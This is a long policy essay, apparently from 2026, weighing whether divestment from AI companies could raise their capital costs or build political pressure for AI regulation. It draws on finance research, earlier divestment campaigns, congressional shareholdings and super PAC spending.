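Another approach is to look at what managers believe. *Climate Capitalists* draws on conference calls in which companies mentioned their own cost of capital. Until 2016, greener and more polluting companies gave similar figures. Greener companies then came to see their capital as cheaper, as sustainable investing grew rapidly. These figures also predicted well how much the companies later invested. This may be the best evidence that ethical investing affects real projects, since a manager who thinks capital has become more expensive may cancel a data centre even if the market has barely moved. But climate policy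 and the price of clean energy also changed a lot after 2016, so it is hard to separate their influence from that of investors. AI managers currently have little reason to think capital has become more expensive, since one of their competitors has just held the largest public offering ever.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), by Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, is the most serious challenge to the model. It measures how the American stock market responds when large groups of investors buy or sell for reasons unrelated to general economic news, and estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the market's total value by about $5. Many funds can't simply buy when prices are low. A fund that must keep 60% of its money in shares has little room to buy more from investors who want to sell, and an index fund holds whatever its index contains.

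The multiple of five applies to money that leaves the stock market. When investors sell one company's shares and buy another's, the effect on the price is smaller, because one company is easier to replace than the whole market. The estimates Gabaix and Koijen discuss for this case are closer to $1 of value for every $1 moved. The effect of selling AI shares falls somewhere in between, because companies that make up 40% of the index are hard to replace.

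Suppose investors sell 2% of all AI-linked shares and put the money into other industries. If prices fall by 1% for each 1% of shares sold, AI share prices fall by 2%. With a duration of 25 years, that raises the cost of capital by 8 basis points, or about $6.6 million a year for the $8.2 billion campus. If the investors bought bonds instead and the multiple of five applied in full, prices would fall by 10% and the cost of capital would rise by 40 basis points, or about $33 million a year, which could matter to a project with thin margins. Both increases last only as long as the sellers stay away, and both would be smaller for a young developer whose profits lie far in the future, because the same fall in price is spread over more years.

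I find Gabaix and Koijen's account of how funds behave more realistic than the assumption that the market is full of flexible neutral investors. If their figures are right, divestment from AI could have an effect ten or more times as large as the main estimate. But investors would still have to sell 2% of companies worth many trillions of dollars. Studies of companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid have found that divestment had little effect on their share prices, even though that campaign was much larger than any AI developers face.

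### How companies pay for AI development in 2026

Share prices matter more to companies that need to raise money, and until recently the largest AI spenders hardly needed to. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Their investment is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. These figures cover everything the five companies build or buy, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

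AI companies still pay for much of their infrastructure with cash from their operations. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. That outside funding would be around $500 billion a year. Even if every investor and lender refused to provide it, the richest companies could keep building with their own earnings, though more slowly.

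Corporate bonds have filled most of the gap. The five big American technology groups sold just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short study by the Bank for International Settlements. One estimate of their 2026 bond sales is $228 billion to $296 billion (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

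The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses a wider measure that includes other companies and some privately sold securities. It found that borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the bonds issued this year by financially sound companies outside the financial sector. Apollo's estimate is nearly half, probably because Apollo defines AI-related debt differently.

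Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the bond market, pays for many data centres. A technology group and its partners set up a separate company to own the data centre. Outside investors own most of this company, which borrows from private credit funds and other institutions to pay for it. The technology group takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent repays the loans. The group gets the computing power while most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

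Seven large technology companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet and made over $2 trillion of other guarantees and purchase commitments, according to the Federal Reserve. These totals are the maximum the companies might have to pay, spread over many years, so they can't simply be added to the companies' debts.

Developers that aren't on a stock exchange raise money in private funding rounds, selling new shares directly to a small group of investors. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese group SoftBank. Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in developers, which then spend much of the money on chips and cloud computing. Critics call this circular financing. These investors may accept a poor return on their shares because they also profit as the developer's suppliers.

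The last source is public offerings, the largest of which is Anthropic's, at $81.3 billion. They raise a lot of money at once, but only about a tenth of what the five big groups expect to spend this year.

### Where refusing new money could matter

Other investors can also buy the new shares or bonds that somebody turns down. Berk and van Binsbergen expect little effect when ethical investors refuse to fund a profitable project, because plenty of others would fund it. In Anthropic's offering, for example, the shares rose so much on their first day that the banks could very likely have found other buyers at the offer price if a few investors had refused.

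Refusing to lend should matter more where few others can or will step in, as with the riskiest data-centre debt. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold much of this debt. Private credit funds get some of their money from pension funds, so if a few large pension funds declined to join the next fund, a weaker builder could face higher borrowing costs or be unable to borrow. If the same pension funds declined to buy Alphabet's bonds, its borrowing costs would barely change.

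Lenders also get to choose more than once. A shareholder can sell only once, but a company with a five-year loan must repay or replace it when it comes due. If its lenders no longer want to lend to it by then, it has to find new ones, perhaps at a bad time.

Researchers at the University of Oxford found that it is easier to block bank lending than share purchases. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share, but only a limited number of banks can arrange a multibillion-dollar loan. A campaign can name those banks and press them to adopt a policy against such loans. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and the electricity companies that supply them. A bank that withdrew from AI could therefore affect a project at several stages, although private credit funds might take over its loans at a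 higher interest rate.

Interest rates would have to rise a lot to slow the industry on their own. If refusals added a tenth of a percentage point to the interest on all $680 billion of this year's borrowing, the borrowers would pay $680 million more a year. The five big groups' investment budget is more than a thousand times that. But if refusals left a builder unable to get a loan at all, it couldn't build.

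If a data-centre builder fails because it can't raise money, another company might build in its place. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites has become as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. If that access is what limits construction, a stronger company could buy the failed builder's site and use its power connection. Refusing to fund the first builder would then change who owns the data centre, and perhaps delay it by some months, but would not much reduce the computing power available for AI. To slow AI, campaigners would have to withhold money from enough builders that funding became the main limit on construction.

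A government could do this more thoroughly than a campaign. The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes that federal policymakers keep pension funds out of speculative securities linked to data centres, possibly by requiring them to sell what they hold. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants to protect savers from losses. Such a rule would remove a whole class of lenders and prevent them from returning when yields became attractive. But the rule is itself regulation, so it would do little for people who hope that divestment will lead to regulation.

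### What a company does when money is short

A campaign that made capital more expensive could also make some companies behave worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue studied how American companies' greenhouse gas emissions changed when their financing became cheaper or more expensive. Companies with the lowest emissions per dollar of revenue hardly changed, but those with the highest polluted considerably more per dollar when financing became more expensive, and less when it became cheaper. Hartzmark and Shue argue that this happens because cleaner production takes years to pay off, while existing dirty methods bring in cash immediately.

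An AI developer that is running out of cash might make a similar choice. Safety research and long tests before release cost money now and bring in little revenue, so the developer could cut them, release a model early, or accept a military contract it would otherwise have turned down. Nobody has measured whether AI developers do this. They also differ from polluters because training a more advanced model is a large investment that pays off later. A developer short of money may have to postpone its next model as well as its safety work, and people who fear advanced AI might accept that trade-off.

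If selling existing shares changes the cost of capital by less than a basis point, it won't push any developer to cut its safety tests. Developers might cut them if campaigners block loans or funding rounds, and this risk is greatest at weaker developers, which depend most on outside money.

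## How could divestment make AI regulation more likely?

Selling AI shares could change what legislators do even if it hardly changes the cost of building a data centre. It might damage the industry's reputation, reduce the number of people who gain when AI companies do well, leave the companies with less money for politics, or convince investors that regulation is coming. Damaging the industry's reputation looks the most promising, mainly because AI companies are already unpopular and have far more money than they need for politics.

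### How an industry becomes disreputable

Ansar and colleagues expected stigmatisation to hurt oil companies more than lost funding would, and they based their account of stigma on research on organisations. A company with a bad reputation has usually done something that its competitors haven't. Stigma is broader because people see a deep flaw in the company and stop judging it on its own record, just as hardly anybody asks which tobacco company treats its staff best.

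The process has six stages, in a scheme that Ansar and colleagues adapted from the management scholars Devers, Dewett and Belsito:

1. People encounter conduct that seems to break a social norm, and they hold a company or industry responsible.
2. The company defends itself, and they reject its explanation.
3. The wider public, including people with no strong opinion, tries to make sense of the competing accounts.
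4. Critics and others begin to punish or shun the company.
5. One discrediting image crowds out all others, even among people who used to defend the company.
6. Customers, suppliers, employees and politicians change how they deal with it.

Divestment fits best at the fourth stage. A university that sells its shares for moral reasons publicly shuns the company, and people who respect the university may conclude that something is wrong with the company. Ansar and colleagues argue that politicians prefer to deal with companies that have good reputations, because a tainted one could lose them votes. If AI companies became tainted, legislators would have less to fear from voting to restrict them and would find it harder to justify defending them.

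The process stops early if people accept the company's explanation, and AI companies have a better one than tobacco companies had. Some of their leaders say openly that advanced AI is dangerous, but argue that careful developers should build it before careless ones do. The MisAnthropic Statement tried to discredit this explanation by accusing Anthropic of racing to build what it warns against.

Stigma can also fall mainly on a single company. Ansar and colleagues expect it to be worst for companies whose words and actions seem to conflict, and they note that an industry's scapegoats are often not its largest members. Anthropic could easily become one. Its competitors might then gain customers, and Congress could hold angry hearings about Anthropic without passing a law that binds the other companies.

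Restrictive legislation followed almost every divestment campaign that Ansar and colleagues reviewed, but they reviewed only nine. The environmental group WWF-UK paid for the study.

Before any of this can happen, respected institutions have to sell, which can be expensive even if they have little invested in the industry. When Cambridge University commissioned *Divestment* (Quigley, Bugden and Odgers, 2020), a report on fossil fuels, fossil fuel companies made up only 2.8% of its endowment. But the university invested through dozens of outside managers, few of whom would have excluded the whole sector for one client. Its investment office calculated that full divestment would mean giving up these managers and losing about £40 million a year in returns. A similar endowment would face the same problem with AI companies, and probably has much more than 2.8% of its money in them.

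### Did the fossil fuel campaign change the debate?

Bill McKibben launched the fossil fuel divestment campaign in 2012 with an article calling the industry "Public Enemy Number One". Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used text-analysis software to look for the campaign's influence in 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They describe the results in *How Bill McKibben’s radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, published in The Conversation.

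As news coverage of divestment spread rapidly, previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax and a limit on total emissions received more attention. The financial press began to write about "stranded assets", meaning coal mines or oil fields that lose their value because nobody is allowed to use them. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England were soon discussing these as a financial risk, although few of them would have called an oil company a public enemy.

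Schifeling and Hoffman explain this by the radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984, using the example of the American civil rights movement, in which Martin Luther King seemed more moderate to white Americans once they had heard Malcolm X. The effect can also reverse, when the public blames a whole movement for its most extreme members. Some demands are too extreme to help anybody. Naomi Klein's call to "shred capitalism" had much less influence on the coverage than McKibben's campaign.

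Schifeling and Hoffman probably give divestment too much credit. In University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman says that few journalists were writing about stranded assets or cap-and-trade before McKibben. But a bill to create a cap-and-trade system, in which companies trade pollution permits, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 after a great deal of coverage. Governments were also preparing for the Paris climate conference during the last years of the study, which would have brought carbon taxes into the news anyway. And news coverage of carbon taxes has not led to a federal one in the United States.

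The movement for AI regulation already has a radical flank in PauseAI and ControlAI. Asking a pension fund to sell shares sounds mild compared with their calls for a worldwide halt or a ban on superintelligence, so divestment would probably do little to make mandatory safety tests look moderate. Divestment might do more to bring AI regulation into the financial press. An analyst who wouldn't write about human extinction might well write about a $10 billion data centre that would become useless if Congress capped the size of training runs.

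In 2021 political scientists also tested directly whether hearing about divestment changes people's minds, using four survey experiments with about 3,900 people in the United States, India and South Africa. In three of them, participants read a mock news article about 1,000 organisations that were considering whether to sell their fossil fuel investments. The researchers varied whether the organisations sold, how much selling would cost them and how diverse the organisations were. The fourth experiment included a real campaign video from 350.org, McKibben's group.

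None of this measurably increased support for climate policies, and opinions of fossil fuel companies barely changed. A costly sale had no more effect than a cheap one. Participants had taken in the news, since those who read about organisations selling were more likely to think divestment was becoming common.

The researchers suggest that views on climate change are too entrenched for one article to shift. Views on AI may be less settled, because the subject is newer and divides the political parties less clearly, so news of divestment might have more effect. A real campaign also lasts for years and can recruit people who go on to lobby and protest. Supporters of fossil fuel divestment told Quigley and colleagues that it had revived the environmental movement, especially among the young. If they are right, the students who spent years arguing with their university's trustees may have influenced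 politics more than the sale of shares did.

### Do shareholders vote differently?

Advocates of divestment also hope that people who no longer profit from AI will be more willing to regulate it. Some good experiments have tested whether owning shares changes political views, although none used AI shares.

For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before Israel's March 2015 election. They randomly chose 1,036 of them to receive financial assets and used the rest as a control group. The assets were worth $50 or $100 and followed the prices of Israeli or Palestinian shares. Those with assets could buy or sell part of their holding each week for up to seven weeks. Participants answered questions about politics in separate surveys that seemed unrelated to the investments.

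In the control group, 36% voted for parties sceptical of peace talks and 25% for parties that wanted to restart them. Among people who had received assets, the sceptical parties' share was 4 to 5 percentage points lower and the pro-talks parties' share was 4 to 6 points higher. This shift was large for $50 and was still there a year later.

Participants who no longer held their assets by election day changed their votes at least as much as those who still did, which suggests that they weren't voting to protect their investments. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market had taught people to think about what conflict cost the economy. Someone who has watched Nvidia's share price for ten years might likewise keep the political views this encouraged long after selling.

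A second experiment, described in VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, dealt with views on regulation. Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo gave 1,560 of 2,700 adults in England £50 to invest over six weeks. On questions of economic fairness and inequality, the investors moved to the right by 9% to 12% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also became less favourable to market regulation and taxation, especially if they had traded real company shares with real money. People who traded with pretend money showed no detectable change. The investments' performance made little difference, which suggests that a crash in AI shares would not turn their owners into supporters of regulation.

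Both experiments gave people investments and encouraged them to pay attention to them, whereas divestment takes investments away, often from people who hold them through a pension or an index fund and never look at them. Owning these investments probably hasn't affected their views much, so losing them probably wouldn't either.

Divestment also passes the stake to another investor, and a neutral buyer is probably less interested in regulation than the seller. A sale by a large pension fund might still make regulation more likely. If CalPERS sold all its AI shares to a few hedge funds, more than two million Californian public employees and pensioners would no longer depend on those shares, and their representatives in Congress would have one less reason to worry about the share price. But a state has to make up any shortfall in its pension fund, so state legislators would first want to know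 what the sale would cost.

### Legislators who own AI shares

There is stronger evidence that legislators' own investments affect how they vote. Peterson and Grose (2020) compared the shareholdings of members of the House of Representatives with their votes on five economic measures between 1999 and 2008. Members who owned shares in companies that would gain from financial deregulation tended to vote for it, and those with bank or car company shares tended to vote for the 2008 bailouts. The pattern held for four of the five votes, according to NC State's *Study Suggests Financial Holdings Influenced Key Votes For House Lawmakers* (2020). The exception was a deregulation bill that Congress had bundled into a much larger package.

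It is hard to tell whether owning bank shares caused members of Congress to vote for bank rescues, because a member who believes in banks may both buy their shares and vote to rescue them. In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, Tahoun and van Lent (2019) found that members whose wealth was exposed to the financial crisis were almost 60% more likely to vote for the bank bailout than members whose wealth was relatively safe. To test whether wealth itself affected the vote, they looked at the 2008 returns on the pension plans of members' spouses, which a member's opinion of banks shouldn't affect. These returns were also strongly related to the vote. That makes a causal effect more plausible, although a spouse's pension may still reflect household characteristics that the researchers couldn't measure.

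Members may also be protecting the market as a whole. Good Authority describes Christian Grose's analysis of the August 2011 vote to raise the federal debt limit, when a refusal could have caused a crash. Grose estimated that a member with $30,000 in shares and the same amount in a retirement account had a 59.8% chance of voting for the increase, compared with 78.3% for a member with $1.5 million in each. By contrast, an older study of farm votes, which Peterson and Grose cite, found no direct effect of members' agricultural holdings.

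At least 105 members of Congress or their immediate families had AI investments in September 2026, and 44 of these members sat on committees that deal with AI safety, consumer protection, chips or trade with China, according to *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry* (Moore, 2026). *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* (Moore and Shaw, 2026) gives a slightly later count of 106 members, with investments worth between $82.8 million and $325 million. The range is wide because members disclose values only in broad bands.

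President Trump, who can veto legislation, held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, according to Kadoa's *Who in Washington owns and trades Nvidia stock*. The Trump Organization says independent managers run the accounts.

An ordinary divestment campaign doesn't affect these holdings, because it asks institutions such as universities to sell their shares. Campaigners could instead ask members of Congress to sell. They would need to persuade only about a hundred households, and local newspapers would probably be interested in the answers. Nancy Pelosi took a similar position during the 2008 crisis, when she said that members with a possible conflict of interest over the bailouts should divest.

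Jordan Carr Peterson, one of the two researchers behind the 1999–2008 study, suggests that members of Congress should give up individual shares and use mutual funds or blind trusts. This would help less with AI than it once would have, because a member who exchanged Nvidia shares for an S&P 500 fund would still have a large stake in AI. Personal shareholdings also can't be the main obstacle to an AI law, since about four-fifths of Congress disclosed no AI investments in these counts and Congress still hadn't passed one.

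### Would AI companies have less to spend on politics?

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections. About $170 million of this was crypto money, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

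Divestment almost certainly wouldn't make it hard for the AI industry to raise the $80 million its super PACs spent on the midterms. Anthropic raised about a thousand times as much in its public offering. Much of the political money also comes from the personal fortunes of executives and investors. If a campaign lowered AI share prices by 2%, a founder with $10 billion of shares would lose $200 million on paper, more than twice what the super PACs spent, but would still have $9.8 billion.

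A company under threat may even spend more on lobbying. Its lobbying budget probably depends on how much it would lose under a law, and a small rise in its cost of capital would hardly change that amount.

Selling shares in every developer could also hurt the side that favors regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs. The president of OpenAI and some of its investors financed Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and says it wants tighter regulation. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. Campaigners may not trust Anthropic's idea of regulation, but making the company poorer would do little to weaken the opponents of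 regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single Democratic primary in New York, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June, but told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

After the primaries, the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to close general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how much the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future had also passed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, where it is harder to see who is behind an advertisement.

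The networks held back even though they had plenty of money, so their unpopularity seems to have restrained them more than a lack of funds did. This suggests that damaging the industry's reputation is a more promising strategy for campaigners than trying to bankrupt its lobbyists. However, the change came from voters' anger about data centres and jobs. No large investor had sold AI shares on moral grounds, so divestment didn't cause it.

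Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, and so did the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival group with reason to play up the loss, called it "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. AI may have had little to do with some of these defeats. But White argues that such committees influence Congress largely because legislators fear them. A legislator who watched the industry's candidates lose in November has less reason to fear voting for an AI bill.

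### What if investors expect regulation?

Investors value a company by the profits they expect, and regulation can reduce those profits. Ansar and colleagues thought the expectation of regulation could matter more than the share sales themselves. If campaigners convinced the market that a carbon tax was likely, even investors with no moral objection to oil would hold fewer oil shares.

Ansar and colleagues compared two oil producers to show how much investors' doubts can lower a company's value. In June 2013 the Russian company Rosneft pumped slightly more oil than ExxonMobil, yet the market valued Rosneft at $88 billion and ExxonMobil at $407 billion. They attribute the gap to Rosneft's reputation for weak governance, which made investors less confident that its reserves would turn into profits for them. The companies also differed in other ways, including debt and taxes, so the stigma of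 weak governance can't explain the whole gap.

Once the share price reflects the risk of regulation, a new law does less damage to shareholders. Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 a share without a cap on training runs and $60 with one. If investors think the cap has a 10% chance of passing, the share trades at about $96, and shareholders lose about $36 a share if it passes. If they think the chance is 70%, the share trades at about $72, and they lose about $12.

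| Chance of a cap, according to investors | Share price | Loss if the cap passes | Gain if the cap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $96 | $36 | $4 |
| 70% | $72 | $12 | $28 |

The company still has good reason to fight the cap, because its shares are worth $40 more without it, whatever investors expected beforehand. At 70%, shareholders have less to lose if the cap passes but much more to gain if it fails. Resistance weakens only if people mind a loss more than they regret a missed gain, or if they decide that the law is coming anyway and start to negotiate its details.

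Expectations of regulation may have more effect on what companies build. A developer that expects a cap on the size of training runs has less reason to order a data centre that only a run above the cap could fill. If it builds a smaller one, the cap will cost it less, and fewer construction workers and lenders will have a reason to oppose the law. In some economic models, a policy can become more likely if enough investors expect it.

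But it is unclear why divestment would lead investors to expect a law. A church that sells its AI shares knows no more than anyone else about what Congress will do. Traders would learn more from a committee vote or an election result. Several American pension funds sold their tobacco shares partly in response to a 1994 move towards stricter federal regulation, so in that case some of the influence went from regulation to divestment.

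### Does AI have a substitute?

Critics of AI divestment think the comparison with fossil fuels is misleading. Solar power and batteries became cheap during the 2010s, so investors could leave oil without losing money and governments could restrict coal without causing power shortages. On this view, universities pledged to divest at about the time when doing so stopped costing them money, and divestment had almost no effect of its own. Fossil fuel use falls when governments make fuel more expensive or clean power cheaper. The critics say AI has no equivalent of solar power, so investors will not leave it unless forced to.

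Advocates reply that alternatives to fossil fuels became cheaper partly because investors who left fossil fuels helped to pay for them, and that the lower prices then made regulation easier to pass. They also argue that AI has substitutes. The specialised software, personnel staff and document-review interns that companies use AI to replace still exist, and some do the job better.

The timing of fossil fuel divestment doesn't show whether cheaper clean power caused it to spread. The first American college to divest did so in 2011, before solar power was cheap in most places, and by May 2020 about 1,200 institutions had made some commitment to divest, according to Quigley and colleagues. The number grew as clean power became cheaper, as the critics would predict, but a campaign spreading from one university to the next would have grown during those years anyway.

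The advocates' feedback loop works poorly for AI, although they are right that people can do many of AI's jobs without it. Investment in solar factories made solar panels cheaper, but moving money from Nvidia into supermarkets or government bonds doesn't make interns cheaper to employ. Employers will still compare interns' wages with the price of a chatbot.

The lack of a substitute matters more for some laws than for others. A ban on using AI at work would take away something millions of people rely on, and they would complain, but a cap on future training runs would leave them with the models they already have. For most users, this year's model can substitute for a more powerful one next year, and it costs nothing extra to develop. Legislators could therefore restrict the most dangerous development without taking away much that voters use now, though voters would lose medicines and other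 advances that a stronger model might have produced.

### Growth, China and the armed forces

Governments that rely on AI for economic growth have their own reasons to be reluctant to limit it. According to Moore, Microsoft's AI business brings in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year and Amazon's cloud division more than $25 billion.

If divestment pushed AI shares down sharply, politicians might first try to rescue the industry. In Peterson and Grose's study, the members of Congress who owned bank shares voted to save the banks. Members who own AI shares could do the same for data-centre builders, citing the pensions and jobs at stake. A slow decline in the industry's popularity would be safer for campaigners than a crash, although a crash that the public blamed on the companies could also lead to tougher laws, as the 2008 crisis eventually did for banks.

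Rivalry with China is a harder problem. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists the race between companies and between countries first among the reasons no pause has happened. Politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow their own country down, because the leading country expects to gain economic and strategic power. In February 2026, Combs reported in *Protect what's human* that the White House was trying to remove limits on American AI companies to keep the country's lead, and to weaken local laws it considered burdensome.

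Divestment does nothing to reassure legislators who fear falling behind China. An American pension fund can refuse to buy Anthropic shares, but it has little influence over a Chinese developer that raises its money in China. If divestment slowed only American companies, legislators would worry more about falling behind, which would strengthen the case against regulation. PauseAI therefore wants an international treaty, and cites the agreements that banned blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Divestment could help bring about a treaty only by changing what governments want to negotiate.

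PauseAI also sees an opportunity in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A halt at any of the three would stop the industry. But all three are profitable, and neutral investors can easily buy their shares, so selling those shares is a weak way to apply pressure. PauseAI proposes lobbying the companies and the governments that have power over them.

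Rivalry with China matters less for some laws than for others. An American rule that makes developers report accidents gives China almost no advantage, while a unilateral cap on training might give it a large one. Campaigners can therefore argue for reporting rules without waiting for an agreement with China, but they probably can't do the same for a cap.

Armed forces are also customers, and they don't care whether an industry is respectable. Investors have excluded arms makers since the 1970s, but governments still buy from them because they want the weapons. A defence ministry that wants the best available AI will probably keep buying it no matter how many universities sell their shares. Legislators could respond by exempting military systems from a new law. That would make the law easier to pass, but a military laboratory could then train models that the law forbids everyone else to train.

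### What voters want and what Congress has done

Most Americans already favour regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Polls have since shown growing anxiety, especially about jobs and misuse (Combs, February 2026).

Many people who tell pollsters they want AI regulated, however, care more about prices or health care when they vote. They also mean different things by regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had recently gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence when it spent $8 million on advertisements to build support for regulation. The advertisements were about children, friendship and the hands that built America, presumably because the organisers thought these subjects would persuade more people than human extinction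 would. A legislator who responds to that public might protect children from chatbots or restrict data centres without regulating the training of more powerful models.

Legislators have started to respond, at least in words. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company, warned that AI could escape human control and might cause human extinction. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, rejected a moratorium and asked developers to regulate themselves. Moore reported that the House then left, without passing a law, for a recess that was due to last until after the midterms.

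Congress failed to act even though the public was worried and insiders had given a very clear warning. News that a university had sold its shares would add little to that concern or that warning. Divestment could help more by organising people who are already worried. Legislators can't tell from polls which voters will still be angry about AI in two years. A few hundred teachers and bus drivers who have attended every pension board meeting for two years are harder to ignore, because they also vote in primaries and know how to get their colleagues to join them.

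## Did earlier divestment campaigns lead to new laws?

People who hope to regulate AI through divestment can cite a 2013 Oxford study. Ansar and colleagues wrote that campaigners had lobbied successfully for restrictive legislation in "almost every" divestment campaign they reviewed. Their examples were South Africa, tobacco, Darfur and adult services, which mostly means pornography. Laws did follow divestment over South Africa and Darfur, but some of the most important tobacco regulation came before divestment. It isn't clear that divestment was decisive in any of these cases.

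### How the Oxford researchers chose their cases

Ansar and colleagues based their predictions on how comparable campaigns had turned out, rather than on the details of the fossil fuel campaign itself. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this the outside view. They tried to include every earlier divestment campaign they knew of, even when they had little data on it, and ended up with nine.

This was a sensible way to avoid picking only famous successes. But the outcomes they list support "almost every" much less than one would expect.

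| Outcome listed | Campaigns |
|---|---|
| A named restrictive law | South Africa, Sudan |
| High taxes | Alcohol, tobacco |
| Disapproval of some companies, but no law | Arms |
| None ("NA") | Biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power, adult services |

Even if taxes count as restrictive legislation, the total is only four campaigns out of nine. Governments were also taxing alcohol and tobacco long before the divestment campaigns began. Ansar and colleagues may have known of other laws they left off the list, including one on adult services.

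They also found that divestment campaigns tend to spread in three waves, and that all the earlier ones began in the United States:

1. Religious groups sell first, along with organisations whose work brings them into contact with the problem. In 1980, Protestant and Catholic churches pledged to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa. In the case of tobacco, the American Cancer Society and the World Health Organization were among the first. The sums are small, but many people hear about the issue.
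2. Universities, cities and some other public institutions follow. Well-known universities such as Harvard and Columbia make it easier for others to join.
3. The campaign reaches the wider market, including large pension funds and investors abroad. Fund managers start to offer products that leave the industry out.

By this scheme, divestment over the dangers of advanced AI has not properly reached the first wave, since no group of churches or professional bodies is known to have divested for that reason. The fossil fuel campaign moved faster. Within about three years of its start, six colleges, 17 cities and 11 religious institutions had promised to divest.

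Congress passed its main law against apartheid during the second wave of divestment, before the campaign had reached most of the market. If other campaigns worked the same way, AI campaigners might not need to win over the largest pension funds before a legislature acts, but one law is weak evidence for this.

### South Africa

Activists first proposed divestment from South Africa in the 1960s, and it began on a large scale in 1978. Richard Knight counted 155 American colleges, 90 cities, 26 states and 22 counties that had imposed economic measures against South Africa by 1990. Carpendale cites these figures in a review for Animal Ask, a group that advises animal charities on which campaigns to run. In October 1986, Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto, banning new American investment in South Africa and restricting loans and trade.

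Much of the selling came before the Act and could have helped cause it, but Knight's totals run to 1990 and include later action. Harvard and Columbia sold in 1986 and 1987, too late to have had much influence on Congress. Some of the state actions were themselves laws. When a state legislature orders its pension fund to sell, it is divesting and legislating at once, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the other.

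The banks' withdrawal did more financial damage than the sale of shares. Seafirst, a bank in Seattle, stopped making new loans to South Africa in December 1984, and the Bank of Boston followed in March 1985. In July the North Carolina National Bank, which had lent more there than any other regional bank, also stopped all new loans. In August Chase Manhattan quietly told its South African customers that it would not renew their loans, and most of the remaining American banks soon did the same. American bank loans to South Africa fell by $757 million between March and September.

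Knight counted $4.7 billion in American bank loans to South Africa in 1984, about a fifth of the country's foreign debt, and $3.2 billion at the end of 1985. Other researchers counted $1.3 billion for 1985, partly because they included only the banks in their sample. Either way, South Africa could not easily replace these lenders. It imposed exchange controls and had to negotiate with more than 300 banks. By 1986, 82% of its debt was due within a year, up from 56% in 1982.

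It is unclear how much the banks were responding to campaigners. South Africa's government declared a state of emergency in July 1985 after months of unrest, and a banker concerned only with risk might have stopped lending then. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and several other countries also had debt crises in the 1980s. Voters and members of Congress also saw the unrest on American television.

The banks' departure may still have made the Act easier to pass. A bank that has already stopped lending to South Africa loses little from a law restricting such loans, so it has less reason to lobby against one. Advocates of AI divestment hope for this kind of effect, but showing that it happened with the Act would require evidence about what the banks' lobbyists did in 1985 and 1986.

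#### What happened to share prices

Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan published the best-known study of the campaign's financial effects in 1999. They used an event study, which measures how a share price moves when news comes out, after allowing for the market as a whole. For each company, researchers first work out how its shares normally move with the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

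Here α (alpha) is the company's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β (beta) is how strongly its shares respond to market moves. If alpha is zero, beta is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%, the company's shares should rise by 1.2%. If they rise by only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%, which the researchers attribute to the news.

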